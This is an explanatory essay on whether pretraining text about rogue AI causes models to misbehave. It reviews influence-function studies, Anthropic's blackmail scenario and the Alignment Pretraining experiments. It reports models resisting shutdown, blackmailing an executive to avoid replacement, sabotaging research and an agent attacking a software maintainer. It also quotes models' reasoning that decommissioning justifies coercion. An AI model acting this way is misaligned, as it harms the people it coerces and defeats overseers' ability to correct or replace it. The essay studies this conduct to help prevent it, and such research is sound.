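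A *language model* is a program that learns to predict how a piece of writing continues. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, including novels, film summaries, news and arguments about AI. The model learns how many kinds of speakers talk and act, including AIs. In *post-training*, the developer teaches it to play a particular AI, a helpful and harmless assistant, but this training can't cover every situation. If the model meets a situation that post-training didn't cover, and it resembles the opening of a story about a rogue computer, the most likely continuation may be that the computer rebels. The model then writes that continuation, which may be an actual email if it has been given an email account.

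*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) gave this idea its usual name, *self-fulfilling misalignment*, meaning misalignment that people cause by predicting it. TurnTrout is Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who was thinking at least as much of blog posts by worried researchers as of novels. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real.

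Small experiments show that a model can take its character from a description. Transformer describes one in which researchers trained a model on sentences saying that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The clearest case Transformer gives from a commercial product involves research papers, not fiction. While Anthropic was training its Claude 4 model, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's earlier studies. Anthropic had published the transcripts, which had probably ended up in the training text.

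### HAL and the man in the desert

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence about fiction. It looks for the training passages that most affected a particular answer by estimating how the model would change if one more copy of a passage were added to its training. The paper applies this method to an exchange in which a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it enjoys "living and learning".

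For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), the most influential passage found was the countdown from Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two*. HAL tells the crew how much it enjoys working with them, and one of them begins to think HAL is lonely. This is the reformed HAL, which is about to help everybody escape, so a sympathetic computer influenced the model's refusal more than a murderous one did.

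The second passage has no computer in it, only a man dying of thirst in a desert who watches a snake and drinks his car's wiper fluid. Another influential passage is about living with chronic illness. In a comment on Turner's post, Bronson Schoen complained that Turner had quoted HAL and left out the desert passage, which suggests that a model can learn about wanting to live without any science fiction. Schoen is surely right. Nearly every character in literature wants to stay alive, and a developer couldn't remove them all.

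A much smaller model had learned cruder associations. The passages that most influenced its answer merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. Grosse and colleagues interpret these results cautiously because they could search only a fraction of the training text, studied models before post-training, and found that influence is usually spread over many passages.

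### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested its models in a scenario much like a thriller. The AI handles email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that the company will soon take it offline and replace it, and that the man responsible is having an affair. Willison writes in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on his technology blog, that Anthropic first reported the results for its own Claude Opus 4, which often threatened to expose the man unless he called off the replacement. Anthropic then tested 16 models in all.

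Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of test runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Nobody had told the models to behave badly. The Decoder notes that the 96 per cent figure comes from a text-only version of the test.

These figures don't measure how often an AI would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because an AI reading someone's email would rarely find both an order to shut it down and a means of stopping the shutdown. The test is still a good way to find out whether a model will behave like the computers in takeover stories.

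Something similar has also happened outside a test. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library. When the volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, although nobody was threatening to shut the agent down.

### What Anthropic thinks went wrong

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's post-training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like the blackmail. They decided that the larger problem was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat and hadn't covered cases where the model works by itself with tools such as email. They suggest that in the blackmail test, the model treated its instructions as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned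 in pretraining about AIs in such stories, "most likely" from science fiction.

The first piece of evidence comes from a different scenario, in which the AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved significantly worse when it was given other names, chosen at random, than when it was called Claude, though it still behaved badly fairly often as Claude. This fits the idea that the model was playing a character, but it doesn't show where the character came from. Anthropic had trained the model to be good as Claude, so changing the name might have weakened the effect of that training.

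The researchers also had another model write stories in which an AI lives up to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the principles it wants Claude to follow. The stories totalled 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and weren't about blackmail or anything like it. Models trained on them misbehaved less. In a larger experiment, the researchers combined stories with other documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories contributed to the improvement, since adding about 12,000 of them to the documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

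A model blackmailed people less after training on stories about AIs having difficult but ordinary conversations, but this doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail. Such stories might also help a model whose bad behavior came from crime novels, office gossip or its own reasoning. Testing the claim about science fiction would require removing science fiction from the training data, and *Teaching Claude Why* reports no experiment that does this.

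Stories weren't the most efficient remedy either. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of staged temptations in which an assistant does the right thing, and the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more examples to about 1. Chats in which a *person* has the ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice did just as well, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

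The change shows in what the models write. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was an ethical grey area, but that their main goal was to serve American interests and they couldn't do that once decommissioned. After training on the advice chats, a model in the same position wrote that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid shutdown is "exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down". M-5 reached much the same judgment about itself, but only after it had killed people. The training also rewards models for writing this way, so what they write is weaker evidence of a conscience than their refusal to send the threat.

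Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never commits blackmail or the other bad acts in these tests. The scores of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, call for more caution because they partly reflect training on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out bad behaviour that their tests don't catch.

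### Four models with different reading

A fairer test is to train several models from scratch on different text and compare them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same sort of text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

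The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of multiple-choice questions with one good and one bad answer. They had Claude write the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, the model is in Agent-4's position and chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to Agent-4 itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, so that they could test whether a model had learned anything more general.

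The table gives the percentage of bad answers. The last column is for the first set of questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Ordinary text and bad examples | 51 | 40 | 21 |
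| Ordinary text and good examples | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ordinary text, with bad examples only near the end | 67 | 60 | 42 |

Adding good examples made by far the biggest difference, and it also worked on the held-out questions. Removing the discussion of AI helped much less. A developer worried about stories like *The Terminator* would therefore do better to add good examples than to remove those stories, and adding text is also much easier.

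The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. The ordinary model chose the bad answer 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had hardly learned to behave badly. It may just not have learned firmly what a good AI does. It also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, which pulls a score towards 50. Adding bad examples throughout training made little difference to the first set of questions and none to the held-out set. The effect is clear only when the bad examples came in roughly the last tenth of the training before post-training. Those models chose the bad answer well over half the time.

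The last column shows an odd result. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout gave fewer bad answers than the ordinary model, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to find and correct. I wouldn't conclude much from this, though, because the model given the bad examples late ended up worse than the ordinary one, and the researchers trained each model only once.

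The good examples have limits too. The researchers wrote them to match the situations in the test, and even the held-out questions are about similar dangers. The models only chose between two answers and didn't have to take any action. When the researchers gave all four main models further training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, every one became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on good examples.

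### How much of this is about fiction

Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI using a list of terms that includes HAL 9000, Skynet and GLaDOS, as well as the names of AI companies, safety organisations and technical methods. The list also catches any document in which a word such as "robot" appears with one such as "dangerous". It flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining text, including a news report on military ethics and a podcast transcript with an advertisement for a course on networking. We therefore can't tell from the improvement from 45 to 31 per cent what novels and films contributed, because research papers, news and forum posts were removed too.

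Tice and colleagues separately tested fiction about good characters, with disappointing results. They trained one model on out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gains a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They trained another on nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Neither did nearly as well as the model trained on documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, though the second did somewhat better than the ordinary model when the researchers told it that it was that being.

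This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, in which stories helped a good deal, but the two sets of stories were quite different. Huck's companion is a supporting character, and most of the text describes the river, whereas Anthropic's stories centre on the AI and explain why it acts as it does. Anthropic also used much larger models, which may be better at applying a lesson from one situation to another. It is hard to say which difference matters until somebody trains both kinds of model on the same stories.

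ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists *Alignment Pretraining* among its posters for 2026. Tice and colleagues have released their models and their artificial documents, so other groups can check the results without paying for the training, which cost about $35,000 a model.

### Blaming the writers

When an AI company attributes its model's blackmail to science fiction, critics can reply that novelists didn't ask to have their books used as training text and didn't give the model access to an email account. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind *AI 2027*, anticipated this kind of argument in March 2025. In the first comment on Turner's post, he agreed with its claims but asked for a clear statement that people should keep discussing how AI might go wrong. He expected others to use the idea as an easy way to mock anyone who worried. Turner first thought this too defensive, but later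 added a note telling readers to intervene in AI training rather than in human discussion.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame Anthropic's own safety training. They say science fiction supplied the behaviour that appeared where this training was thin. That is a reasonable division of blame, but quoting only the part about science fiction would misrepresent their account.

Another critic, a science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article, thinks the stories aren't to blame. The writer argues that fictional machines resist shutdown because it makes sense for them to, and that a clever enough real machine would reach the same conclusion without novels to copy. Stuart Russell makes the same argument with his coffee-fetching robot. When models explain why they chose blackmail, they tend to write that they can't pursue their goal once decommissioned, which supports the argument.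 But a model could also have learned this argument from its training data, which includes many explanations of Russell's robot.

Both explanations may be partly true. A model could learn from stories that AIs care about survival, then work out that the affair would be useful. If so, better training text should help today's models more than future ones. Raemon, another commenter on Turner's post, expects this and thinks a far more capable AI would rediscover the bad ideas by itself, but nobody has yet been able to test that.

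Even if the stories do some harm, it is too late to unpublish them, as Martin Randall pointed out in the same discussion, using *2001* as his example. So the people who train AI need to know that such texts may be dangerous, and they can't find that out unless somebody writes about dangerous AI.

### Stories written for machines

Developers can leave these stories out of the training data. They can also label them as good or bad examples, so that the model learns what a rogue computer is without imitating one. According to Transformer, this could work even if people labelled only some of the stories, because the model might recognise the rest.

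Others would rather write new stories. The *AI 2027* team has suggested, half-jokingly, giving an AI a million stories in which AIs behave well and cooperate with people. *Transformer* mentions a $5,000 grant to an organisation exploring an "AI fiction publishing house". Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs in some of their experiments, and thank Aaron Silverbook and a group called Hyperstition for curating them. Few of these stories will have a human reader, and their literary quality probably doesn't matter.

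What happens in the stories does seem to matter. Anthropic wrote many of its stories to show an AI with what it calls good mental health, which includes setting boundaries, coping with its own mistakes and staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think this helped but admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

The good documents in the Tice study often describe an AI that considers doing something terrible and decides against it. Tice and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the documents worked better than filtering, since a model whose training data never mentions the temptation gets no training in refusing it. Even the most hopeful fiction of this kind therefore has to explain why a machine might be tempted to do harm, because it can't otherwise show the machine resisting.
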